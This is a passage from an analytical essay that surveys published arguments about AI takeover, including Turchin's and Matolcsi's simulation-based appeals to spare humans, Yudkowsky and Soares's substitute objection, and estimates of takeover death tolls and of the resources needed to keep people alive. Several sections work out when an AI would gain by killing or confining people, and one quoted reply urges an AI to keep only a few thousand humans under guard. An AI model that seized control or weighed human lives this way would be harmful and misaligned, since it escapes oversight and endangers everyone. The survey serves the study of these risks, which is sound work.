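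*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) assumes that evolution must pass several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps in time *T* is then proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six steps, the paper's middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Many stars will last much longer than the Sun, so most civilisations should appear far in the future, which makes humans look surprisingly early.

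Their explanation is that "grabby" civilisations, which expand fast and visibly change the space they control, will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. Their model has three parameters:

- **The number of hard steps**, which they estimate from the timing of events in Earth's history.
- **The rate at which grabby civilisations arise**, which they estimate by treating the present date as typical of when one might start.
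- **The speed at which they expand**, which they estimate from the fact that nobody can see any. If they spread slowly, large parts of the sky would look different.

Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

An empty sky fits both the grabby model and a universe in which humans are probably alone. The grabby model assumes that expanding civilisations exist and predicts where they must be, while Sandberg and colleagues ask whether there are any at all. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a more recent proposal, suggests that machines could already be spreading through a sky that looks empty to us, if they expand without harvesting energy on the scale of galaxies. The paper recommends looking for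 alien artefacts and faint traces of technology, which an expanding AI could do with its own probes.

Simulating human history could still help the grabby model by estimating what proportion of non-expanding civilisations later become grabby, which nobody knows. Hanson and colleagues calculate that this galaxy is likely to have had even one other non-expanding civilisation only if that proportion is below about 1 in 10,000, assuming such civilisations last a million years on average. An AI could estimate the proportion for humans by counting how many simulated histories led to expansion. If 1 in 100 did, and humans are typical, the galaxy has probably never had another civilisation.

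Neither approach estimates what aliens want. Sandberg and colleagues estimate the number of detectable civilisations regardless of their aims, and a paperclip maximiser and a benevolent empire would look the same in the grabby model if they expanded at the same speed. The best argument for simulating humans is therefore that it might reveal the goals of alien AIs, which other methods have so far not estimated.

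### What the answer would be worth

Information is useful to an optimiser only if it could change what the optimiser does. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists choices that depend on what else is out there, such as whether to colonise the galaxy, whether to contact aliens, and whether to fight or cooperate with them. He gives particular attention to the "Dark Forest", a universe in which civilisations stay hidden because any stranger might attack. He regards superintelligence as still science fiction.

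Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of resources and a 10 percent chance of meeting a hostile rival. It would lose 300 units in an attack, and defences that would prevent the loss take 50 units to build. Without more information, the AI does better to leave itself undefended, because its expected loss is only 30 units. If it could find out for certain whether a hostile rival lay ahead, it would build defences only when it needed them, and would spend 5 units on average. The knowledge would therefore be worth 25 units, or 2.5 percent of everything it has. If the AI had a galaxy, using one star for a few centuries to get this knowledge would take a far smaller share of its resources.

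However, simulations would give the AI frequencies, not certainty. If they raised its estimate of the danger from 10 to 12 percent, its expected loss would rise to 36 units, which is still less than the defences would use. The AI would do what it had already planned, so the simulations would have been worth nothing. In this example, they would be worth running only if they might show that the chance was above one in six.

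An AI might also detect a rival civilisation before it arrived. Hanson and colleagues think grabby civilisations expand at more than about three-quarters of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that started a billion light years away and expanded at three-quarters of the speed of light would arrive about 330 million years after the first light from its expansion. At 99 percent of the speed of light, it would arrive about 10 million years after that light. An AI with good telescopes could use that time to prepare. Forecasts from simulations would matter more if rivals expanded without visible signs, or if defences took longer to build than the warning allowed.

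Knowing another AI's goals may matter less for defence than for trade. Almost any ambitious AI would want resources, so a cautious neighbour could prepare for it without knowing what it wanted them for. *Our Reality* acknowledges that its thesis might fail for this reason, since game theory may make all superintelligences predictable to each other. It also acknowledges that estimating their goals directly may take fewer resources than simulating their makers, and that civilisations may be so rare, and space expanding so fast, that the AI never meets anyone. To trade, an AI would have to know what the other side valued. But once they were in contact, it could ask, or study what the other AI had built, and it would learn more from that than from simulating someone else's ancestors.

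### Deals with civilisations out of reach

A variant of the argument works even if the AI never meets anyone. It relies on acausal deals like the one in Turchin's equation, but between AIs. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another, too far away for any signal to reach, wants staples. Each has some material better suited to making the other's product than its own. If each expects the other to reason as it does, both may decide to make some of what the other wants, and both end up with more of what they value.

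To take part, an AI would have to estimate what such distant AIs want without being able to ask them or see what they have built. Simulated civilisations would be one of its few sources of evidence. There would also be far more possible partners. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom considers the beings whose preferences dominate the cosmos as a whole, including possible superintelligences and galaxy-sized civilisations. His cosmos includes everything that exists, even other universes. An AI that accepted this reasoning could find simulations worth running even if it were sure that it was alone in the observable universe.

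But an AI could never check whether its forecasts about these partners were right. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a commentary on Bostrom's essay, compares the study of superintelligence to astrobiology, which has no alien life to experiment on. A superintelligence could study itself, but it could not test its ideas about minds beyond its reach. The wider the range of civilisations it hoped to deal with, the less it could learn about the others from one species on one planet. And an AI that cared only about what its own actions could cause would see no point in making staples for a stranger who could never find out, or in simulating humans to learn whether the stranger would like staples.

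## The case for sparing humans in case they prove useful later

An AI that had no work for humans, and nothing to learn by simulating them, might still find a use for them one day. Turchin therefore advises an AI to spare people for now, because it could still kill them later but couldn't undo their extinction. He wants it to put off every irreversible act until it has either finished improving itself or built a complete model of the universe, whichever comes first. He applies the same reasoning to individuals, because each death destroys information that the AI might later find useful.

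Miller, Häggström and colleagues add in their *Appeal to AI Superintelligence* that an AI about to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now. The more it expects to learn, the more it should value being able to decide later.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose that sparing humans costs an AI 10 units of resources. It sees a 1 percent chance of finding a use for them, and the use would be worth 5,000 units more than the best substitute. On average, waiting gains the AI 50 units for a cost of 10, so it should wait. If the chance were below 0.2 percent, or the use were worth less than 1,000 units, it should not. In general, waiting pays if

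q × B > c

where *q* is the chance of finding a use, *B* is how much more humans would be worth than the best substitute, and *c* is the cost of waiting.

An AI that could recreate humans from stored records would have less reason to wait. If recreating them took 200 units, the most it could lose by killing them would be about 200 units, and avoiding a 1 percent chance of that loss is worth only 2. Waiting would be worthwhile only if recreation took more than 1,000 units. Miller and colleagues ask the AI whether it is sure that keeping humans takes more resources than killing and resurrecting them, but they give no figures, as a reply on LessWrong points out. The reply, written to persuade a future AI not to keep most of humanity, expresses doubt that the comparison favours keeping people when there are nearly eight billion to support. It recommends keeping a few thousand, on the grounds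 that conserving a species such as the three-toed sloth doesn't require a billion animals.

The value of waiting also falls as the AI learns. Suppose each century of waiting loses the AI 10 units, and the chance of finding the 5,000-unit use is 1 percent in the first century and half as large in each century after that. The expected gain is 50 units in the first century, 25 in the second, 12.5 in the third and 6.25 in the fourth. The fourth century's gain is smaller than the 10 units lost, so an AI that has found nothing after three centuries should stop waiting. One reader of the *Appeal*, answering in the role of an AI with a pointless goal, similarly predicted that it would keep people while it was unsure but would not stay unsure for long. Chakrabarti (2025), who revised the *Appeal* as *Epistle to the Successor*, asks only for a delay of perhaps hundreds of years.

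Keeping humans alive in case they prove useful should be most valuable to an early AI, because it has the most left to learn. But an early AI may also have the most to lose by waiting. Turchin wrote in 2024 that killing humans may be very useful to an AI while it is taking over, and becomes less useful at later stages.

In his letter, Turchin replies that deciding whether to spare humans would also use resources. To settle all his arguments, the AI would have to model the universe and the other AIs in it. It might save resources by sparing people and returning to the question when it is the size of a galaxy. But this would protect people only until such modeling took few of the AI's resources, and an AI that improved quickly might reach that point within a few years.

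### Uses an AI might discover

Turchin lists several ways human consciousness might matter. In one interpretation of quantum mechanics, conscious observers make quantum states settle into definite outcomes, so the universe might behave differently without them. The brain might be an unusual kind of quantum computer. A machine without feelings might need people in order to study feeling. He gives each idea at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true, and admits that a mature AI could exploit any special mechanism in the brain without keeping the people.

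Chakrabarti suggests that humans may handle information in a way that complements the AI's, and that a few people among billions produce ideas unlike anything before them. The rest maintain the civilisation and the gene pool that those few come from. This argument needs no unusual physics, and it gives the AI a reason to keep billions of people, whereas most arguments from usefulness would justify keeping only a sample. It fails if a superintelligence could get equally unusual ideas by running many different minds of its own.

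People might also be able to tell an AI that it has misunderstood its goal. Turchin warns that an AI that kills its builders may never learn the correct goal. This would matter to an AI that wanted to do what its builders meant. A paperclip maximiser would gain nothing by learning that its builders had wanted something else, because it would still want paperclips.

Miller and colleagues offer to have people build machines that would look for ways humans could be worth keeping, if the AI gives humanity a few more centuries. This offer is worth little to an AI that can build better machines for the same search.

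### Something to trade with aliens

Humans might be valuable to aliens even if the AI had no use for them itself. Besides the sales Turchin suggests, Miller and colleagues propose using humans as ambassadors to other biological species. Chakrabarti imagines the AI displaying Earth as an ornament and using its knowledge of humans to understand other evolved species that act in groups.

All three letters also appeal to the AI's reputation. Aliens who learned that it had killed its makers might refuse to trust it. Miller and colleagues think aliens might be able to tell the original humans from recreated ones if they had picked up Earth's radio signals or been watching all along. In that case the AI could not repair its reputation by recreating people.

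A sale needs a buyer who wants humans in particular and has something to offer in return. An alien AI that wanted only staples would buy humans for information or resale, and information is easier to send than people. According to the hostile reply, most aliens are likely to be machines. It suggests that the AI ally with those that had also escaped their makers' control. Even aliens who cared about the AI's reputation might not hold the killing of humans against it. They could reason that the AI killed humans because humans could not hold it to a bargain, and that it would keep its word to a partner who could.

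The AI might also have to wait the 200 million to 2 billion years that Hanson and colleagues expect before a first meeting. If it discounted the future by 1 percent every million years, it would value a sale 200 million years away at 13 percent of its price, and a sale 2 billion years away at almost nothing. Turchin considers the possibility that aliens are already watching the Solar System, which would put the AI's reputation at risk today. He gives this less than a 1 percent chance in one part of his letter, but elsewhere in it he calls the chance that humans live in a kind of alien zoo significant.

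### Good conduct in a test

An AI might also spare humans in case it is living in a simulation whose owners are testing it. Unlike in the argument about the Fermi paradox, the AI here is the subject of the simulation, and it gains from sparing people only if the owners reward it for doing so. The two arguments support each other in one respect, because the more often AIs simulate the period when AI first appeared, the more likely an early AI is to be in such a simulation.

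The idea goes back at least to 2007, when Rolf Nelson posted it on a message board called SL4. As Turchin describes it, Nelson promised that if humans built a friendly AI, it would simulate possible rogue AIs and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real rogue AI could not tell whether it was one of the simulated ones. Turchin's version does not depend on humans on Earth succeeding, because the testers could be aliens, or an AI checking the next version of itself. He also suggests nesting one simulation inside another, so that an AI that broke out could not be sure it had reached the real world.

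Commenting on an early draft, Donald Hobson objected that an AI might care only about the real world. Nothing such an AI did in a simulation would matter to its goal, so it should act as if its world were real. Turchin answers that real observers, such as aliens, might be watching a real AI, and that testers might release an AI into the real world only if it passed their test.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, deals with Hobson's objection more directly by offering payment in the real world. He proposes that if humans succeed in building a safe superintelligence, their descendants should do the following:

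1. Simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI, accurately enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over.
2. Watch whether that AI changes its own code so that it will never harm people and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
3. Give each AI that does this 10 planets in the real universe, and give the others at most a computer to run on.

The AI has to change its code before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real, and it forfeits the reward if it tries to find out first. It may later become confident that its world is real, but by then its code will prevent it from harming anyone.

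A paperclip maximiser that spares Earth gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in a simulation that rewards sparing people. If *p* is the chance that it is in such a simulation, it should spare people when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11 (about 9 percent).

Running more simulations would raise that chance, but each one adds to the bill. Suppose a fraction *s* of civilisations like ours keep control of their AI, and each of these runs N simulations and offers X planets in each. For every real AI that has taken over, there are then *s*N/(1 − *s*) simulated ones. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be any of them should spare people if

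N × X > (1 − s)/s

The left side is the total number of planets that each successful civilisation gives away, so a few simulations with large rewards work as well as many with small ones. Each successful civilisation has to give away more than one planet if half of all civilisations succeed, and more than 999 if one in a thousand does. A civilisation with a galaxy could easily spare that many.

Nate Soares thinks success may be far rarer than that. In a rough calculation that Matolcsi quotes, Soares imagines humanity needing 75 coin flips in a row to go its way. By the formula above, each survivor would then owe about 4 × 10²² planets, and Soares doubts that survivors could buy even one star for the losers with everything they had. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad. He also argues that humanity's chances as of 200 years ago may be what matters, since today's position could be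 hopeless even if many histories that began the same way turned out well.

The survivors would also have to want to give up some of their planets in exchange. Soares expects them to find better uses for those planets. Matolcsi promises to contribute from his own share if he lives to have one, and thinks enough others would join him. He accepts that people who want only the greatest total happiness would consider it a bad bargain.

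Matolcsi's prices also affect how many people the AI would keep. He would pay 10 planets for leaving humanity alone, with a deduction for each person killed in the takeover. He would pay only 2 if the AI left some smaller population free, or if it killed everyone and ran their scanned minds in a virtual world. A paperclip maximiser would choose whichever option left it with the most planets. The testers could change that choice by changing the prices. Turchin, for example, suggested in 2024 that they should refuse to count an AI as friendly if it merely froze everyone.

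### Turchin's estimates

Turchin has estimated the chance that sparing humans matters at least twice.

| | Chance of the situation | Chance that sparing humans then matters | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (2021) | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Simulation (2024) | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Meeting aliens (2024) | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The 1 percent in the 2021 row comes from multiplying a 10 percent chance that the simulation tests the AI's behaviour by a 10 percent chance that the test is about violence towards its creators. Turchin presents these as minimum figures. He thinks benevolence would take less than a millionth of the AI's resources, so he calculates that the benefit would be at least 5,000 times greater than the resources used. In 2024 he added the two risks together and concluded that sparing humans removes about a 2 percent risk to the AI's survival.

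None of these numbers was measured. In the second estimate, the chance of being in a simulation is a fifth of what it was in the first, and the chance that sparing humans would then matter is ten times as high. The result also affects Matolcsi's offer of 10 planets. If an AI thought it had only a 1 percent chance of being in a simulation that rewards it for sparing people, the testers would have to offer more than 99.

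In the letter, Turchin claims that humans hold 1 percent of the utility of all the resources an AI could have. This claim is weaker still, because he doesn't derive the figure and says only that humans' uses are many, varied and hard to calculate. His later estimate could provide a derivation, since removing a 2 percent risk of losing everything is worth 2 percent of everything. But the claim would then be only as reliable as the four guesses behind that estimate.

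He also relies on the number of his arguments, which he puts at around 40. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right and they were all independent, there would be about a 4 percent chance that at least one was right. But many are not independent. For instance, several fail if nobody is watching the AI.

### Small chances on the other side

Turchin compares much of his reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs anything a believer might give up. A standard objection is that other small chances may cancel that one out. The hostile reply raises this objection to the *Appeal*, suggesting that the simulation's owners might be AIs testing whether humans enslave machines. Such owners might reward an AI for breaking free. Humans could also do the AI real harm, most obviously by building a rival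 with a different goal.

Turchin answers that the two sides are unequal, because an AI that spares people can still kill them if they become dangerous, and can make the danger as small as it likes. This is a good answer for a mature AI that no rival could threaten. But an early AI might not learn that people were building a rival AI until the rival existed, when killing its builders would no longer help.

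If sparing everyone removed a 2 percent risk of losing everything but left a 3 percent risk that people would build a successful rival, the AI would do better to kill everyone. Keeping a few thousand people under guard, with a 0.01 percent risk of a rival, might give it most of the benefit with almost none of the danger. The hostile reply recommends roughly this, in a space habitat where the AI controls the air supply. That would satisfy an AI that wanted humans for information or trade, but not simulators who insisted on freedom for everyone.

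An AI might also ignore very small chances, because otherwise anyone could control it by inventing a large enough threat or reward. Turchin replies that the chance of being in a simulation is not small. But the AI's decision depends on the chance that its simulators reward it for sparing humans, which his own figures put at 0.5 to 1 percent. His argument therefore fails if the AI ignores any chance below 2 percent, but not if it ignores only those below one in a million.

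The AI also has reason to distrust letters from people pleading for their lives. A reader told Turchin that even the deals and questions he exempts from this objection could be misleading or made in bad faith. Turchin responded that his stake in the outcome might help him find strong arguments, and that a promise to simulate rogue AIs gives an AI information it may not be able to work out for itself. Matolcsi hopes that an AI will read his post for the same reason. A sincere promise is evidence that some humans would want to give the AI planets in return, but the AI would still have to judge whether anyone like them will ever have planets to give.

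### How the AI's goals and decision rule matter

Matolcsi thinks an AI would be easiest to persuade if it wanted only to survive or to finish a limited task. It would have little use for an extra planet and would lose everything if simulators switched it off, so even a 0.5 percent chance of being in a test might be enough to persuade it. He at first hoped that such an AI might hand power to a successor that shared human values. He later agreed with a reader that this was unlikely, because other civilisations could also run simulations and make competing offers. A paperclip maximiser is harder to persuade, because every planet it gives up means fewer paperclips.

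Any agent that weighs outcomes by their probability can use the option-value argument, including one that cares only about paperclips. Chakrabarti says the argument assumes a value system derived from utilitarianism, but that is a stronger assumption than it needs.

An AI with a different decision rule might decide differently even if it assigned the same probabilities. If it tried to avoid the worst possible outcome, it might find being switched off by simulators and being destroyed by a human-built rival equally bad. If it cared only about what its actions caused in its own world, it would ignore any reward outside that world, however many planets the simulators offered. It could still spare people for a future trade with aliens if it was patient enough to wait for one.

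## The case that usefulness would not save humans

Turchin and the others who expect an AI to keep humans each name particular things humans could do for it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer all these proposals at once in the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, where they write that "happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem".

### The substitute objection

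Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An indifferent AI keeps humans for a purpose only if they are the best means to it that the AI can get.
2. Whatever humans do for the AI, something else could do.
3. A superintelligence could design and build that something else.
4. The substitute would take fewer resources than people do, especially people who are healthy, happy and free.
5. For almost any purpose, therefore, the AI would use a substitute.

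The first premise follows from what an optimiser is. The second is hard to deny for ordinary work, because no law of physics requires a human body to do it. The third is plausible for a mature AI, which could use the human brain and body as working examples and improve on them. The fourth is the least certain, because it depends on the cost of machines that nobody has built.

In his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares supports the third premise with the example of cows. People keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the matter in a cow into something more useful. If people learn to grow meat cheaply in laboratories, there may be far fewer cows. An AI might likewise trade with humans only until it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that works without payment.

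Cows also show why Yudkowsky and Soares specify happy, healthy and free people. Farmers keep cows alive but not free, and an AI that needed human workers could treat them the same way. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that humans would have a good future than to doubt that they would survive.

The second premise fails if the AI needs humans themselves rather than something they do. A buyer who wants living humans, for example, won't accept robots. The word "almost" allows for such cases, but Yudkowsky and Soares think they are rare.

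They also argue that an AI could bring about far more futures without flourishing humans than with them. That count proves little by itself, because some futures are much more likely than others. They suspect that people who propose uses for humans start from an outcome they like and then invent reasons an AI would choose it. Such reasons could still be right, but the suspicion is a fair caution about a list like Turchin's.

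### A cookie for $77

Yudkowsky makes the same objection using the example of selling a cookie for $77 to Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. He chose $77 because it is about the same fraction of Arnault's fortune as the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

Arnault will buy a cookie for $77 only if it is worth more than that to him and the seller has one to sell. But however much he would enjoy it, he won't pay $77 if he can get a cookie for less elsewhere. The seller could at least lower the price, whereas humans can't live on less than their upkeep, even if a machine could do their work at a hundredth of that cost.

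The same conditions apply to a panel of human scientists who check an AI's designs for mistakes:

- **Does the AI want the service?** Probably. Even a superintelligence could make mistakes, and a flaw in a space probe would be expensive if the AI had already built a billion of them.
- **Is it worth more than the price?** Suppose the panel catches flaws worth 500 units of resources a year and needs 100 units of upkeep. The AI gains 400 units.
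- **Can the AI get it more cheaply?** Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to design a wide range of AI minds, more varied than humans and using much less energy. Suppose these minds catch flaws worth 450 units and use 5. The AI then gains 445.

The designed minds are the better choice in this example, although they are worse at the job. The AI could use both, but the humans would then be worth their upkeep only if they caught more than 100 units' worth of flaws that the other minds missed.

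Whether humans could do that depends on how different their mistakes are from the AI's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may be correlated today because both rely on the same literature, data and assumptions. A superintelligence might have dropped those assumptions, but the minds it designed could share its blind spots. Humans might not share them, since the AI didn't design humans. To reduce this risk, the AI could evolve some minds from random starting points instead. Yudkowsky and Soares give no evidence that artificial minds would be more varied than human ones, and nobody can test this on a superintelligence yet.

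### Whether humans hold back capable AIs

Yudkowsky and Soares think humans already hinder AI in some narrow fields. They write that a human and an AI playing chess together do better than a human alone but worse than an AI alone, though they give no match results. Their claim is plausible because the human can change the game only by overruling the program, and if the program nearly always has the better move, most of those changes are mistakes.

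*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors gained almost nothing from using GPT-4, a language model that outscored them on its own. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 percent for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for the same pattern across many tasks by combining 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested humans alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, which produces text or images, using 420 papers that were almost all new.

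Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. A *g* of 0.5 means the teams scored half a standard deviation higher on average, and a negative *g* means they scored lower.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared with humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Teams compared with the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

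AI helped people in both analyses, but on average, leaving the task to the person or the AI, whichever was stronger, would have worked better. The larger loss in 2026 doesn't show that teams are getting worse, because the margins of error overlap and the loss shrinks to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Only 54 experiments in the newer analysis measured AI alone. AI agents also found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

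The 2024 averages hide a large difference between tasks. When humans were better than the AI, the team beat both of them, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
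| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong places.

A superintelligence would be better than humans at nearly every task, so the losses are more relevant here than the gains. But in more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the human made the final decision after hearing from the AI, an arrangement that an AI in control would not choose. The experiments therefore mostly measure the harm done when a weaker judge can overrule a stronger one. A superintelligence could listen to human advice and ignore it whenever it didn't help.

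The advice might still be worthless. Suppose an AI knows only that it judges 73 percent of hotel reviews correctly, that a human judges 55 percent correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. It should then follow its own answer every time. The human's answers help only if the AI can tell which reviews the human is likely to judge better than it does.

The experiments provide less evidence about humans as workers, because most had the human and the AI work on the same job, whereas Smith's argument from scarce computing power has the doctor and the AI doing different ones. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the human and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average *g* was 0.22, but with so few results the true value could be zero or negative. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues again found better results where humans and AI divided the work, but other differences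 between the experiments could explain this, so they treat it as a lead to follow up. None of these studies accounted for the resources needed to keep the humans alive.

The teams might also improve with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) responds to the 2024 analysis by arguing that people need a chance to learn before they can adapt to working with an AI. Practice could reduce the losses with today's systems, but it would help less with an AI that improved faster than its human partners could learn.

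### Survival without usefulness

Even if humans were useless to an AI, it might not kill them if it cared about them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need two claims to conclude that humans would die. *Resources for Chapter 5*, which introduces this part of their supplement, lists both as central claims. The first is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and the second is that AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

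Ryan Greenblatt accepts much of the first claim and rejects the second. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he considers what would happen if AIs seized effectively all power against their developers' wishes. He expects that everyone would die if the AIs had no motive to keep humans alive, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he puts the chance that they would have at least a slight motive at about 85 percent. He thinks a slight motive could be enough, because sparing humans would take only a tiny share of an AI's eventual resources.

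The motive could be the AI's own concern for people, or payment from someone else who cares about them, such as aliens the AI meets or, as in Matolcsi's scheme, distant civilisations that reward AIs for sparing their makers. The substitute objection doesn't apply to such a buyer, because a machine can't replace the original humans the buyer wants to survive, whereas Arnault can buy another cookie. The humans need no skills, because their value to the AI comes entirely from the buyer's concern.

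Greenblatt puts the chance that a slight motive would not be enough to save humans at about 20 percent. The AI might be too impatient to slow its expansion, be competing with other AIs that would not slow theirs, or never get round to acting on such a small wish. Multiplying the 85 percent chance that a slight motive exists by the 80 percent chance that it would be enough gives about a 70 percent chance of both.

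A reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted the structure of the argument but gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care even a little. The reader put 1 percent on concern picked up in training, 1 percent on deals with humans in other branches of history who kept control of their AI, and 5 to 10 percent on trade with aliens. For aliens to trade for human survival, the reader argued, they would have to mind the loss of humans so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for it. Replacing only Greenblatt's estimate of 85 percent with the reader's lowers the result from about 70 percent to between 8 and 12 percent.

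Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could easily care slightly about the civilisation that made it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks people would spend more than that on many things they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well. He gives about a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, but he thinks complete indifference is a less likely cause than several others. For example, rival AIs might take resources from humans to win a war, or a weak AI might kill people because it could not control them any other way.

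### Whether a little concern would be enough

Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that was truly indifferent, and he added a sentence to make this clear. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he doesn't count it as survival if the AI replaces people with an improved version. An AI that enjoyed having humans around might enjoy puppets made from their atoms even more. The problem of substitutes therefore also applies to an AI with some concern for people, unless it cares about the people who already exist.

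*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, describes ways that slight concern could go wrong. Conservationists might rid nature of parasites that cause agony if they could, and an AI fond of humans might likewise alter humans to suit its taste. If it wanted free people to get what they want, it might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might also count worms as people, or move everyone's mind into a computer and let the first person to master the new environment become permanent dictator.

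These examples show that concern can take many forms, but they don't show how likely the harmful ones are. Christiano replied to Soares that someone trying to help a weaker creature would normally notice if it hated the help and try something else. He argued that even a modest respect for what people say they want would be enough to keep an AI from killing them. Soares doubts that this kind of respect is common among possible minds, because it requires a particular view of whose wishes count and how to satisfy them.

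Yudkowsky also argues that even if Arnault bought random things for $77 each, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases. There are far more things than that to buy, so any particular one would almost certainly not be bought. This is a good reply to anyone who expects an AI to spare humans by accident. It is a weaker reply to Christiano, since humans would not be a random item to an AI they had built and trained.

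Soares is less certain about payment. He finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of human brains and sell them to aliens, though he thinks most people would call that death. He also says he isn't arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid.

### Estimates of how many would survive

The published estimates measure different things, and all of them are personal judgements. Those below assume that AI has taken over.

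| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt (2025) | 25% chance of extinction; half of all people die on average |
| Greenblatt, commenting on Soares's post | At first a 50% chance that more than 99% of people die, later about 20% |
| Christiano | 50% chance that billions die |
| John Clark Levin (2026) | 89% of people die on average |

In reasoning published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt attributes about 15 percentage points of the roughly 25 percent extinction risk to industrial expansion, 5 to the takeover itself and 4 to AIs that actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die. That adds about 26 percentage points to the 25 from extinction, so on average he expects about half of all people to die.

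Levin disagrees mainly about intermediate death tolls, because he expects a superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People would fight back if industry were about to boil the oceans, so an AI that had not yet won would have a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies can limit deaths for a while, but deaths rise sharply once they collapse. He compares this to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board.

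The comparison with airliners is weak in one respect, because an AI, unlike a crash, could choose to keep a few thousand people and kill the rest. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh the pros and cons so carefully, because when today's systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a deluded or malicious persona. If he is right, an AI might kill even people who were useful to it.

His overall forecast, which includes the chance that no takeover happens, has three parts:

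- 29 percent for extinction, or for a tiny remnant of humanity in something like a zoo
- 8 percent for a death toll between 1 and 99 percent
- 63 percent for a death toll below 1 percent

Levin's figure of 89 percent follows if takeovers account for the first two outcomes and the second kills half of humanity on average. On the same assumptions, a takeover would have about a 78 percent chance of ending in extinction or a zoo. That is much higher than Greenblatt's 25 percent, but Greenblatt counts only the death of every human as extinction. Levin doesn't separate extinction from the zoo, so his forecast could be compatible with a good chance that an AI would keep a few people alive.

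## What it would cost an AI to keep humans alive

Greenblatt and Christiano think that even slight concern for people could lead a superintelligence to save many of them, because keeping people alive would take so little of its resources. The amount depends partly on what the AI keeps. Scans of everyone's brains might fit in a diamond weighing 130 grams, less than 1/10²⁵ of the Earth's mass. Keeping people would also have drawbacks besides the material used, chiefly lost time and the danger that people pose to the AI.

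### Matter and energy

Turchin allows 10 tonnes of material per person in a space habitat. Eight billion people would need 80 billion tonnes, which he rounds to around 100 billion. He estimates that the inner Solar System holds about 1.2 × 10²² tonnes of easily available solid material, twice the Earth's mass. Housing everyone would take less than a hundred-billionth of that material.

His benchmark is the International Space Station, which by his figures weighs 300 tonnes and supports six people. That is 50 tonnes per person, five times what he allows, and the station also relies on deliveries of food and spare parts from Earth. He expects an AI to build much lighter habitats, but a habitat that grew its own food and shielded people from radiation all their lives might have to be heavier than the station. The conclusion would hold even if his estimate were far too low, since at 10,000 tonnes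 per person the total would still be under one part in 100 million.

People also need little energy. Yudkowsky's MIRI post estimates that a human body uses 100 watts and all of humanity 800 gigawatts, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing food would take roughly a hundred times as much, because crops store only about 1 percent of the light that falls on them. Keeping industry would also take more power than human bodies use. *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* puts the world's power use in 2019 at 18.35 terawatts, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output.

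Records would be far lighter than people. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilisation could spread to other galaxies, estimates that 100 terabytes would describe the connections in one brain. It also describes storing data very densely in a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom, which serve as ones and zeros. At that density, scans of 8 billion brains would weigh about 130 grams. A few milligrams, Turchin's estimate, would hold human history and a great many genomes, but only a few hundred thousand brain scans.

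| What the AI keeps | Matter | Share of the inner Solar System's solids | Power | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
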